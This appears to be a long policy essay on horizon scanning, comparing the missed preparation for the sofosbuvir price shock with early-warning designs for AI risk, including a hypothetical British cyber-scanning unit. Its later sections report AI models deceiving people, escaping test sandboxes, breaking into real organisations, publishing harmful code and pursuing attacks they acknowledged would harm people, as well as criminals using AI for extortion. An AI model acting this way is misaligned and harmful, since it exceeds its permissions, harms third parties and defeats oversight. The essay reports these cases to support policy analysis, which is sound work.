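The proposal is to do the same with AI disasters. Carpenter and colleagues expect many of the losses to resemble ones that insurers already know how to estimate, because a hospital without power loses about the same amount whether or not an AI caused the blackout. They admit that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than a terrorist attack, or set off other disasters, but point out that in late 2001 people thought terrorism was uninsurable too.

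Such an exercise would estimate the total loss, but M in the formula is only the part of that loss that a warning would prevent, minus the cost of responding. Suppose a disaster would cost $240 billion and responding to a warning costs $1 billion, whether or not the warning is true. If the response prevents a quarter of the loss, M is $59 billion and the threshold is 1.7 percent. If it prevents only 2 percent, M is $3.8 billion and the threshold is 21 percent. The Treasury could ask insurers to estimate the loss twice, once with no warning and once with a month's notice.

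The annual exercise also calls for an estimate of the loss if the scenario happens, but not of its probability. This weakens the essay's claim that the exercise would calm exaggerated fears, since an absurd scenario can have a very large loss. *Dark Speculation* proposed a fuller plan in which one group writes the scenarios and an independent group of underwriters estimates both the losses and the probabilities. The underwriters could then rate a frightening scenario as very unlikely, although their probabilities would face the objection that they are invented.

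The essay has had little direct response, though a reader's comment beneath it argues that insurers have already assessed the risk and refused to cover it. Three months earlier, the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) raised a related doubt, telling the Treasury that the terrorism insurance programme was not designed for cyber risk. Terrorism insurance had largely vanished when the programme began, whereas insurers do sell cyber cover and worry that one event could cause losses for many customers at once. This is mainly a reason not to copy the government's financial guarantee, and it makes an industry-wide loss estimate look more useful. A stronger objection comes from EconoFact, which reports that insurers lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses. If insurers are mostly guessing, the average of 700 guesses could look more precise than it is, so the Treasury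 should publish how widely the estimates differ.

Financial markets might also supply a probability. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, whose buyers earn extra interest but can lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Each developer's interest rate would depend partly on an independent assessment of its safety. If buyers would lose everything in a disaster and demanded four percentage points of extra interest a year, they would presumably put the annual risk below about 4 percent. But a bond can cover only a disaster after which courts and banks still work, so readers could infer little from its price about the worst cases.

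## Turning a warning into a decision

Even an early, accurate warning well above its alert threshold makes no difference until somebody sets money aside, trains staff or opens negotiations. Most of the information governments needed about the hepatitis C drugs of 2014 was public two years before the launch, although governments usually cite those drugs to show why they need scanning.

### What payers could have known about sofosbuvir

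The hepatitis C virus slowly damages the liver. The older treatment relied on interferon, which often failed and which many patients could not tolerate. Doctors therefore told many patients to wait until they became very ill or better drugs arrived, a practice known as "warehousing". As a result, many patients were already waiting for treatment when the new drug sofosbuvir arrived.

The dates in the table come from the Senate Finance Committee's *The Price of Sovaldi and Its Impact on the U.S. Health Care* (2015), in which the staff of two US senators reported on an 18-month investigation of the drug's maker, Gilead.

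| What a payer needed to know | When it became public |
|---|---|
| The drug existed and was in phase II trials | 2010 |
| It had cured every patient who took it in one phase II trial | November 2011 |
| Gilead had bought the company developing it for $11.2 billion | January 2012 |
| A rival treatment from AbbVie had "breakthrough" status with the US regulator | May 2013 |
| It would cost $84,000 for a standard course | December 2013, at its American launch |

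Outsiders were also forecasting the launch. In October 2012, GBI Research's *Hepatitis C Therapeutics Market to 2018* (2012), a market report priced at $3,500, put the drug's launch in 2015, more than a year too late. A free patient-advocacy website had been more accurate that July, when its headline pointed to approval in 2014 for a pill combining sofosbuvir with a second drug. American regulators approved that pill in October 2014. By January 2013, the New England Journal of Medicine had published a sofosbuvir trial, *Nucleotide Polymerase Inhibitor Sofosbuvir (GS-7977) plus Ribavirin for Hepatitis C* (Gane, Stedman and colleagues, 2013).

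The same month, the Economist Intelligence Unit's *The silent pandemic* (2013) warned governments of spiralling costs if they did not plan for hepatitis C. Janssen, a drug company with its own hepatitis C treatment on the way, paid for the report, so a sceptical official might have discounted it.

At least one public scanner had flagged sofosbuvir. In its first years, Sweden's early alert system identified every new medicine that had a substantial economic effect within two years of authorisation, and sofosbuvir was one of those. In England, NICE had a briefing on the drug by May 2014, four months after the European licence, so it must have chosen the topic earlier. The Dutch system was then a light one that, according to Vogler, relied mainly on other scanners, such as AHRQ.

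### What the drugs cost

Sofosbuvir cost $1,000 a pill in the United States. *Prices and Budgetary Impact of New Hepatitis C Treatments* (Iyengar, Tay-Teo and colleagues, 2016) reports a median price of $42,017 for a 12-week course in 26 OECD countries, ranging from $37,729 in Japan to $64,680 in the United States. These figures generally assume a 23 percent discount, because the real discounts were secret. Adjusted for local purchasing power, the price in Poland was equivalent to more than $100,000.

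NHS England thought sofosbuvir alone could cost it £1 billion, about 1 percent of its yearly budget. Medicaid, the American programme for people with low incomes, spent more than $1 billion on the drug in 2014 and treated less than 2.4 percent of its enrolled hepatitis C patients, according to IP-Watch's *US Congressional Study Finds Excessive Profit-Seeking in USD84K Hepatitis Drug Sovaldi* (2015). The Senate Finance Committee reported that at least 27 states allowed the drug only for the sickest patients.

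### A failure to warn or a failure to act?

The Senate staff describe payers as "caught off guard" by both the price and the demand, and ask whether payers can find out enough about what is coming. The description is fair for the price, because Gilead's executives settled on $84,000 only about two weeks before American approval, and no scanner could have reported it earlier.

But a payer could have tried a range of prices. As many as 5.2 million Americans had the virus. If one in ten had wanted treatment and the drug had cost only $20,000, the bill would have been $10.4 billion. A health system that did this calculation in 2012 would have known that almost any plausible price would be a problem.

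The number of patients was harder to estimate. According to the Economist Intelligence Unit, the Netherlands was the only European Union country with data good enough to plan with. NICE estimated that England had about 160,000 patients and said the true figure was probably higher. A ministry that took the November 2011 trial result seriously had two years to commission a survey, so the horizon scanners were hardly to blame if it didn't.

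Payers could also have planned around the rival drug. AbbVie's treatment reached the American market in December 2014, and within days a large buyer had given it preferred status in exchange for a discount. Gilead then told investors to expect an average discount of 46 percent in 2015, up from 22 percent in 2014. A scanner that followed both drugs could have told payers in mid-2013 that they would probably be able to bargain within a year or two. They might then have chosen to treat the sickest patients first and negotiate prices for the rest. Many did something similar anyway, but in a hurry, and patients who had waited years for a cure had to wait again without knowing how long.

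European governments were slow even after the launch. *Pharmaceutical policies in a crisis?* (Vogler, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2016) summarises a count presented at a conference of public payers. Seven months after sofosbuvir received its licence, eight countries had finished assessing how well it worked, nine were still assessing it and eleven had not started. In five of the eleven, the company had not yet applied for public funding. The Dutch official who presented the count concluded that drug companies were controlling the timing, which made it harder for countries to negotiate together.

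Finishing the assessment did not settle the matter either. A French health official told the same conference that sofosbuvir had shown the difference between efficiency and affordability. A drug that cures a serious disease can be worth its price for each patient and still cost a health service more in one year than it can afford. HTA mostly assesses whether a drug is worth its price, but in 2014 the governments' main difficulty was affording it.

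So the scanners could not have told payers the price, but payers already had most of the other information and did little with it. Some had few options. The Senate staff found that the federal health programmes had almost no way to influence the price of a new drug that had no competitors, and an earlier warning would not have changed that.

Sweden had both a warning and a process for using it. *The early awareness and alert system in Sweden* (Eriksson, 2017) describes scanning as completely integrated into the national system for introducing new medicines. *Value appropriation in hepatitis C* (Lindgren, Löfvendahl and colleagues) reports that the government still had to provide an extra 1.5 billion kronor for the regions' hepatitis C treatment in 2015. The warning may have helped the regions argue for the money, but it did not lower the drug's price.

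### Where the briefings go

NICE used England's drug briefings to choose topics, and the NHS normally had to pay for what NICE recommended. A briefing on a promising drug therefore started a process that ended in a funding decision, whether or not any minister read it.

Sofosbuvir went through all of these steps but ran into trouble at the last one. *Hepatitis C drug delayed by NHS due to high cost* (2015) quotes Gilead's British manager welcoming NICE's decision but complaining that most patients would not get the drug until later that year. NICE's *Sofosbuvir for treating chronic hepatitis C* (2015) was published in February, 13 months after the European licence. England had chosen the topic in time and assessed the drug thoroughly, but the NHS had not arranged how to pay for it.

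There was no such process for most devices. NICE appraised a few in much the same way as drugs, but for most of the years when the Birmingham centre did the scanning, the NHS had no general duty to fund a device that NICE recommended. Hospitals decided for themselves. A briefing on a new surgical robot might interest hundreds of managers, but none of them had to act on it.

Other countries have built similar routes from warning to decision. In Norway, a scanning notice goes to a committee of payers, which decides what kind of assessment the new treatment needs. Sweden's four largest regions jointly decide which drugs get an early report, about six months before licensing. Vogler thinks fixed deadlines and scheduled meetings make scanning more useful to policy makers, and warns that policy makers may ignore researchers who work outside the system.

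Access can also fail for more mundane reasons. Britain's Department of Health helped pay for UK PharmaScan, the confidential database of drugs in development, but, as Vogler notes, could not look at it. The database restricted access because companies disclose more when fewer people can see the information, but this also kept the information from the department responsible for the health budget.

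### How much difference scanning makes

Few studies have tested whether scanning changes decisions. *How can health systems prepare for new and emerging health technologies?* (Oortwijn, Sampietro-Colom et al., 2018) reports a discussion among 72 senior people from HTA bodies, industry and other organisations. It describes the evidence of impact as limited, concludes that scanning has not reached its full potential, and calls for a clearer idea of who is supposed to use the results. This verdict is more convincing because many of the participants worked in or near the field and had reason to judge it favourably.

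Mundy and colleagues found that scanning would add little to Australia's system for drugs. The way Australia pays for medicines makes this plausible. The government cannot subsidise a drug unless a national committee recommends it, and a company that wants a subsidy has to apply to that committee. The committee therefore learns about expensive drugs from the companies' applications.

Australia's experience with hepatitis C partly supports Mundy and colleagues' argument. The committee expected the new drugs to cost more than A$3 billion over five years. The government negotiated a deal to pay about A$1 billion over five years for as many treatments as patients needed, as Moon and Erickson described in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2019. Australia gained more from bargaining hard than it could have from an earlier warning. But the subsidy began only in March 2016, more than two years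 after the American launch, and earlier preparation might have shortened the wait. The argument also applies only to products that must pass through a single decision point, which excludes surgical techniques and most devices.

Comparing countries is an obvious way to look for the effect of a warning. Packer, Simpson and Stevens did some of the groundwork in 2006, when they studied how six health technologies spread in ten countries. Such a comparison can show differences between countries, but with only ten it is hard to separate the effect of a warning from the effects of wealth, how hospitals are paid and who approves purchases.

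The International Horizon Scanning Initiative ran into the same problem when it tried to evaluate its own work. It considered measuring whether its members paid lower prices or got drugs sooner, but decided against both because companies' launch plans affect how soon a drug arrives, and many countries base their prices on what others pay, including countries outside the initiative. It chose instead to interview officials about whether they had used its reports. This is practical, but an official can read a report, find it useful and still make the same decision they would have made without it.

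A better test would be to have officials write down their plans for a drug before they read the briefing, and again afterwards. If their plans rarely changed, the agency could save the cost of the briefings. Nobody seems to have done this, although it would take each official only a few minutes.

### Why the work moved to joint bodies

AHRQ's scanning system in the United States shows how vulnerable a scanner is when nobody depends on it. It served AHRQ's own research planning, and DeLurio and colleagues note that the public and other research funders could also use it. But no insurer or hospital had to wait for its reports before making a decision, so no payment or approval stopped when ECRI's contract ended in 2015. This probably made it easier to end the system, though budgets and changing priorities may have mattered more.

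The Dutch had been relying on AHRQ's results, among others. In 2017 they started their own larger system, which looks for innovative drugs two years before they are licensed and estimates prices and patient numbers. In the same year, Lepage-Nefkens and colleagues proposed a joint system for Belgium and its partners, which became the International Horizon Scanning Initiative. They budgeted for eight to ten full-time-equivalent staff a year. This is a lot for one small country but modest when nine share it, and nearly all of the work of finding a drug and reading its trials is the same in every country.

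The initiative lets its member countries decide how to use the information, and they use it differently. One proposed measure of its success is how many of them have made its work a formal step in their own assessments.

The European Union's HTA Regulation goes further by tying early information to a joint assessment. It has applied to new cancer drugs and to cell and gene therapies since January 2025, and will cover drugs for rare diseases from 2028 and all other new medicines from 2030. National experts assess the clinical evidence together and are supposed to finish within 30 days of the European licence. To help plan these assessments, they also report on emerging technologies that may have a major impact.

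This would have removed some of the delay over sofosbuvir, when 20 of 28 countries had not finished an assessment after seven months. It would not have addressed the price, because each country still decides whether to pay and how much. A new hepatitis C drug would also not be covered until 2030.

### Who has to act on a warning about AI

The AI Act gives Europe something like a route from warning to decision. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its facts and reasons. The Commission may then ask the developer for documents, test the model itself, and require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been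 able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

The Commission may act on an alert, but it does not have to. NICE was also free to turn down a topic, but it chose topics on a regular schedule, and officials had to make a decision about each one. An alert about AI could go unanswered while AI Office staff dealt with something else. A deadline for a written reply to the panel would fix this with little extra work.

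Elsewhere, the bodies that know most about a model's dangers often have the least power over it.

| | Can it test an unreleased model? | Can it stop or restrict a release? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | It can demand access to models covered by the AI Act, but its reach before release is disputed | Yes, within the EU |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | If the developer agrees | No |
| CAISI (United States) | If the developer agrees | No |
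| The developer | Yes | Yes |

The British and American institutes can still influence a release. A developer that ignored a serious finding would struggle to defend its decision if the danger later proved real, and it might lose the goodwill of a government that is also a customer. But this influence depends on someone learning about the finding, and the developer can usually ask for some of it to stay confidential.

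Developers' own policies are therefore the main way a test result leads to a decision in most of the world. These policies are no longer purely voluntary, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But each company still writes its own framework and can change it.

### A test that stopped a release

OpenAI used this power in September 2026. After internal tests, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do.

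This is a clear case of an AI test changing a decision. The result went directly to people who could stop the release, and they stopped it before anyone outside had used the model. Health horizon scanners have rarely had such direct access to a decision maker.

It is less clear how much the case tells us about the next one. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. Outsiders do not know how far the model fell short, or whether an earlier model had done nearly as badly and still gone on sale. The delay was short, as a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. That may mean OpenAI fixed the problem quickly, which is what such a policy is for. OpenAI said the same month that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

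A company also weighs costs differently from the public. Suppose a delay costs a developer $100 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm if the warning is right. By the formula for alert thresholds, the developer should delay if it thinks the chance that the warning is right is above 5 percent. But if it would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, its threshold rises to 50 percent. If the chance is between 5 and 50 percent, the public would want the company to act, but a company thinking only of its own money would ignore the warning. Higher liability would narrow this gap, and so would a regulator able to act at the 5 percent threshold.

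Stopping a release also does not stop a company from using the model internally. In November, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Investigating afterwards

The Commission's first big test came after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed break-ins by their AI agents during tests. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of them as soon as that month.

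The reported plan came about four months after Anthropic's first disclosure on July 30. That is fast for a regulator, but it is longer than the 3.6 months in which the time horizon of the best models was doubling, so the investigators may spend much of their time on models that the companies have already replaced.

An investigation could still matter a lot for later models, since developers will look at what the Commission asks for and what it punishes. But the Commission may first have to settle whether the AI Act applies. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers testing before a release. If they are right, the Commission's powers begin roughly when the model goes on the market, and it would have no authority over the earlier stage, when these incidents happened.

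Investigating only the companies that report their accidents also risks teaching others to report less. Aviation authorities have long dealt with this by treating honestly reported accidents more leniently than concealed ones, and the Commission could do the same.

### Who should decide in the United States?

Two proposals from 2026 would give the American government a larger role in these decisions. One would create a council to interpret warnings, and the other would strengthen the body that tests models.

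Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) is an opinion piece by a former head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It proposes an AI risks council where technical leaders from the AI companies would meet weekly with senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese and open-weight models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, what remains unknown and the steps to take.

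The best part of the plan is that the assessment would go to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for what happened next. When a warning goes to everyone, each recipient can assume that somebody else is dealing with it. According to the piece, warnings existed before the September 11 attacks, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Fukushima nuclear accident, but nobody put them together or acted on them in time. The hepatitis C case fits the same pattern.

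The examples are all disasters, so they are somewhat selective. A fair count would include the warnings that officials received in the same years and rightly ignored. A council that meets every week will also feel some pressure to find something alarming each time, and its one reader could tire of its warnings as quickly as doctors tire of drug alerts.

Under the proposal, the council would need no new law or agency. That is true of the meetings, but the official is also supposed to be able to order more government testing, and such an order would have little effect if a developer refused to hand over an unreleased model. The companies would also sit on the council that judged their own models. They would bring knowledge nobody else has, but would also gain a say in how the government saw them and an early view of its concerns. The officials could at least write the final assessment without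 the companies present.

The former CISA head has no obvious financial stake in the idea but does have a professional one, because the council would extend a partnership with technology companies that CISA built while the author led the agency. The piece describes that partnership as imperfect but successful in getting rivals to cooperate.

The other proposal comes from OpenAI, which would be subject to it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. Developers would publish the findings and say how they had responded. Separately, assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine the largest developers, including their internal use of powerful models,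 which release-based tests miss.

This is more than American law now requires, and OpenAI would have to comply with it too. But CAISI could only recommend changes, since its role under the plan is "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a staff shortage, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks, such as California's.

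OpenAI would gain a good deal from this. It would follow one set of rules instead of several, and no regulator could stop its products. Federal agencies would also have to stop using frontier models that nobody had evaluated, which would favour large American developers over foreign ones and over groups that release models for free.

Some of OpenAI's reasons are still sound. A new agency with a veto and too few staff could hold up harmless models for months, and one that made an early mistake might lose its powers. NICE cannot stop a company from selling a drug in Britain either. It has influence because the NHS pays according to its recommendations. A rule on what federal agencies may buy would give CAISI similar but more modest influence.

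The deadline is the weakest point of OpenAI's plan. The less money Congress gave CAISI, the more models would be released untested, and companies that lobbied against its budget would benefit. Congress could keep the deadline but pay for the tests with fees from developers, as the US drug regulator does for its reviews. It could also let CAISI extend the deadline once, for a fixed number of weeks, if the first tests found something serious.

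The two proposals would work better together, since the council would have no tests of its own and nobody would have to read CAISI's results. The White House official could be required to answer every serious finding in writing by a set date, even if the answer stayed classified. If something later went wrong, investigators could then tell whether the testers had missed the problem or the official had been warned and failed to act.

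## A worked design for AI-enabled cyberattack

Attackers have already used AI to break into real organisations, and in November 2026 British officials reported that such attacks had increased. We can therefore design a scanning unit for this risk and check when it would have warned people.

The unit described here is imaginary, and its staffing and volumes are illustrative. It works in Britain and reports to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend their computers.

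### The unit

The unit looks for ways AI could make attacks on British computer systems more frequent or more damaging within two years. It covers criminals and foreign states that use AI, as well as AI models that attack targets nobody asked them to attack. It keeps separate files on the two because closing a criminal's account does not stop a model from misbehaving in a laboratory. It does not cover voice fraud, false news or software flaws unrelated to AI.

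The unit has a staff of five: a head, two analysts, a librarian and an engineer who can test models. They read developers' reports of misuse, results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) and other testers, announcements of open-weight models, and reports from police, insurers and security companies. Once a month, an analyst looks only for evidence that AI-enabled attacks are failing, because such evidence is easy to overlook.

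| Weekly work | Items | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at whatever the search finds | 400 | 2 minutes | 13 hours |
| Reading the leads that remain | 40 | 30 minutes | 20 hours |
| Writing profiles for the panel | 5 | 6 hours | 30 hours |

This adds up to 63 hours a week, or nearly two people's time. The others can test models, follow up old signals and write alerts.

Seven outside experts score each profile on the six-question form for AI signals. Two defend networks, one for a hospital and one for a bank, and two test AI models. The others are a police investigator, an insurer and someone who looks after the computers of several small firms, which often have the weakest defences. At most two of the seven can have ties to an AI developer. They score separately before discussing the profile.

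The unit has two alert levels:

- A **notice** asks the recipient to read two pages and plan a response. The unit issues one when the panel's median scores for stage and novelty are both at least 3, meaning that people outside the developer can use the ability and that it lets amateurs do what used to take experts.
- An **action alert** asks the recipient to spend money and disrupt people's work, for example by telling hospitals and councils to install overdue updates within weeks. It requires a stage score of 4 (anyone can download the model), a novelty score of at least 3, and a harmful attack in which somebody has already used a similar ability.

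An action alert requires both a test result and a real attack, because an error that makes one misleading is unlikely to affect the other. Every alert also includes a probability so the recipient can apply the threshold formula.

Alerts go to the chief executive of the NCSC, who must reply in writing to a notice within ten working days and to an action alert within three. The reply states what the NCSC will do, or why it will do nothing. The NCSC is a sensible recipient because it already advises organisations of every size and runs a free warning service for them.

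The panel follows the schedule suggested for the scoring form, rescoring open signals every three months and immediately after an event such as a new attack. It also rescores a signal if somebody retracts or revises the original evidence. AISI's experience shows why such triggers help. AISI used to let models under test reach the open internet, and judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations. In its *Incident Report*, it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

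A university group with no other role in the unit audits its work once a year. The auditors follow up on a random tenth of the rejected leads, score the predictions that have come due, and publish how many alerts got a reply on time.

### Too many software flaws

The unit does not treat each new software flaw as a signal, because there are too many of them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 officials pointed to a surge in newly found flaws as evidence that AI was transforming cyberattack and defence. Suppose people report 100,000 flaws in a year and attackers exploit 1.4 percent of them. About 1,900 flaws would arrive each week, nearly five times the unit's whole intake, and an alert for every flaw would have a positive predictive value of 1.4 percent.

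The total would still be useful as a single signal. If it had doubled from 50,000 the year before and the exploited share had stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws would also have doubled, from 700 to 1,400, but the percentage alone would not show the increase.

Somebody also has to fix the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and open-source projects in 2026. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project in their spare time cannot deal with hundreds of reports at once.

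Bigger projects cope better. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, as Martin also reported.

A scanning unit could swamp the NCSC in the same way, so it sends at most two notices a month. If a third signal qualifies, the head of the unit has to decide which one can wait and record why. Action alerts have no limit, because they should be rare.

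### What was public, and when

To test the unit on past events, we need a list of what it could have read at each date. The first item is a forecast from May 2025, in which the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, which would mean more attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

The first strong evidence of harm came that August. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. A second criminal, who had little programming skill, had used Claude to produce ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic expected attacks like the extortion campaign to become more common.

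Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* in November 2025. It was highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

There was also evidence on the other side. Anthropic reported that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, cited research in which Google concluded that existing AI attack tools were not very successful and were still being tested.

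The test results then improved sharply. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

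The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and that the two newest models were well above that trend. AISI had made the 4.7-month estimate in February but kept it internal, so a scanner relying on public sources could not have used it until May. AISI also tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. A unit that rescored only when a developer announced a new model would have missed that improvement.

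The last piece was about who could get these abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in June or July 2026, found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open models were also much cheaper. One long test cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

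Reports like these can arrive long after the events. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account two months later. Its next *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* report (2026) came out in September 2026 and covered operations the company had disrupted as far back as December 2025. A two-month delay is tolerable in drug scanning, but it was nearly half the doubling time for cyber tasks.

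### When models under test broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, developers and testers also began reporting attacks that nobody had ordered. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations, which Anthropic found by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. In one, the model reached a company's database, with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic managed to contact two of the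 three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR agreed to investigate all four independently.

AISI had its own incident in July. It found that in 10 of 122 runs, models had gone beyond what the test allowed and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived real people in the process. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

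A scanning unit should record what a model did separately from anyone's account of why, because the explanations changed faster than the facts. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had seemed to believe that everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from AISI's replay of its own incident. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

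Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were. Developers do gain from looking powerful, which is a good reason to limit their seats on the panel. But AISI has no model to sell, and its report is embarrassing for AISI itself.

These cases belong in the unit's file on misbehaving models, but they are also relevant to its file on criminals. In April nobody could tell whether the test results would hold up outside undefended networks. By the end of July it was clear that models could get into at least some real organisations unnoticed.

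### When the alerts would have gone out

The table scores the six signals about specific abilities or attacks. The scores are illustrative and were made with knowledge of what happened later. They measure novelty against the tools available in 2021.

| Made public | Signal | Stage | Novelty | Scale | Speed of spread | Reversibility | Defence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | A criminal uses AI against at least 17 organisations | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
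| November 2025 | A state-backed group uses AI against about 30 targets | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| April 2026 | A model completes a simulated attack on a company | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Don't know |
| June or July 2026 | Open-weight models match closed ones 4 to 7 months older | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| July 2026 | Models under test break into real organisations | 2 | 2 | 2 | Don't know | 3 | 2 |
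| August 2026 | Models under test target real people, with no harm found | 2 | 2 | 1 | Don't know | 1 | 1 |

The espionage campaign was more impressive than the extortion but gets a lower novelty score, because state-backed hackers could already run such campaigns and AI made them faster. The extortion and ransomware cases suggested that people with much less skill could now do serious damage.

The unit would have issued its notice in August 2025, but the action alert would have had to wait for AISI's comparison of open and closed models in June or July 2026. In that comparison, one open model, GLM-5.2, did about as well on long simulated attacks as Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, after both of the attacks Anthropic had reported, so by mid-2026 anyone could download a model probably at least as capable as the ones those attackers had used.

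The outcome comes from the NCSC, which on November 24, 2026 reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the exploited weaknesses were new, and basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

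Counting to the start of September, the notice would have come about a year ahead and the action alert one to three months ahead.

A year is plenty of time to plan. One month is enough for a well-run hospital to install overdue updates, but not to replace equipment that no longer gets them. The unit could have gained time by testing open models itself. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out about two months before GLM-5.2 and matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks, though it did worse on long ones. If the unit's engineer had tested it promptly and the panel had found the short tasks convincing, the action alert could have gone out about four months ahead.

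AISI could also have helped by publishing sooner. It had measured the six-to-ten-month gap in 2025 but first published an analysis in mid-2026. With that figure, a scanner reading about the espionage campaign in November 2025 could have worked out that open models would probably match the attackers' model between March and July 2026.

Officials had also issued warnings. The NCSC published its forecast in May 2025, before the unit's notice and 16 months before the rise. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. So the unit would not have been the first to see the danger. Its main contribution would have been to ask a named person for a specific response and get a written answer.

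### How solid is the outcome?

The NCSC gave no numbers for the rise. Three weeks earlier, according to Martin's report on Horne's speech, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly found flaws. The two statements may be about different things, or the evidence may have changed in between. Investigators may also have found more AI-assisted attacks because they had started to look for them.

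Serious cyberattacks were already rising before the increase the unit is supposed to predict. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* reported that the NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. Nobody has shown that AI caused this rise. Someone who predicted "more cyberattacks" in any recent year would probably have been right.

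A real unit would have to settle this in advance. It could have published this forecast with its August 2025 notice: "By August 2027, investigators will find that an AI agent did most of the work in at least 20 nationally significant attacks in a single year." The NCSC would then have to record AI's part in each attack, which is difficult but would be worth doing even without the unit.

### Warnings that came to nothing

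A fair test also has to include false alarms, and there have been many about cyberattacks. In March 1992, newspapers warned that the Michelangelo virus might wipe data from as many as five million computers on a single day, but it probably hit fewer than 20,000. In December 2021, experts feared a disaster from a flaw in Log4j, free software built into a huge number of programs. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported seven months later that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, perhaps partly because so many people had rushed to fix it.

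Neither of these involved AI, so the unit would have ignored them. But at least two earlier AI warnings would have met the conditions for a notice:

- In July 2023, the press reported on WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards that its seller marketed to criminals. As advertised, it would have scored 3 for both stage and novelty. The seller closed it the next month, and no marked rise in AI-assisted attacks followed within two years.
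- In June 2024, researchers reported that teams of AI agents built on a commercial model could exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers. The ability was real, but the rise that the NCSC reported came 27 months later. With a two-year limit, this counts as a false alarm by three months.

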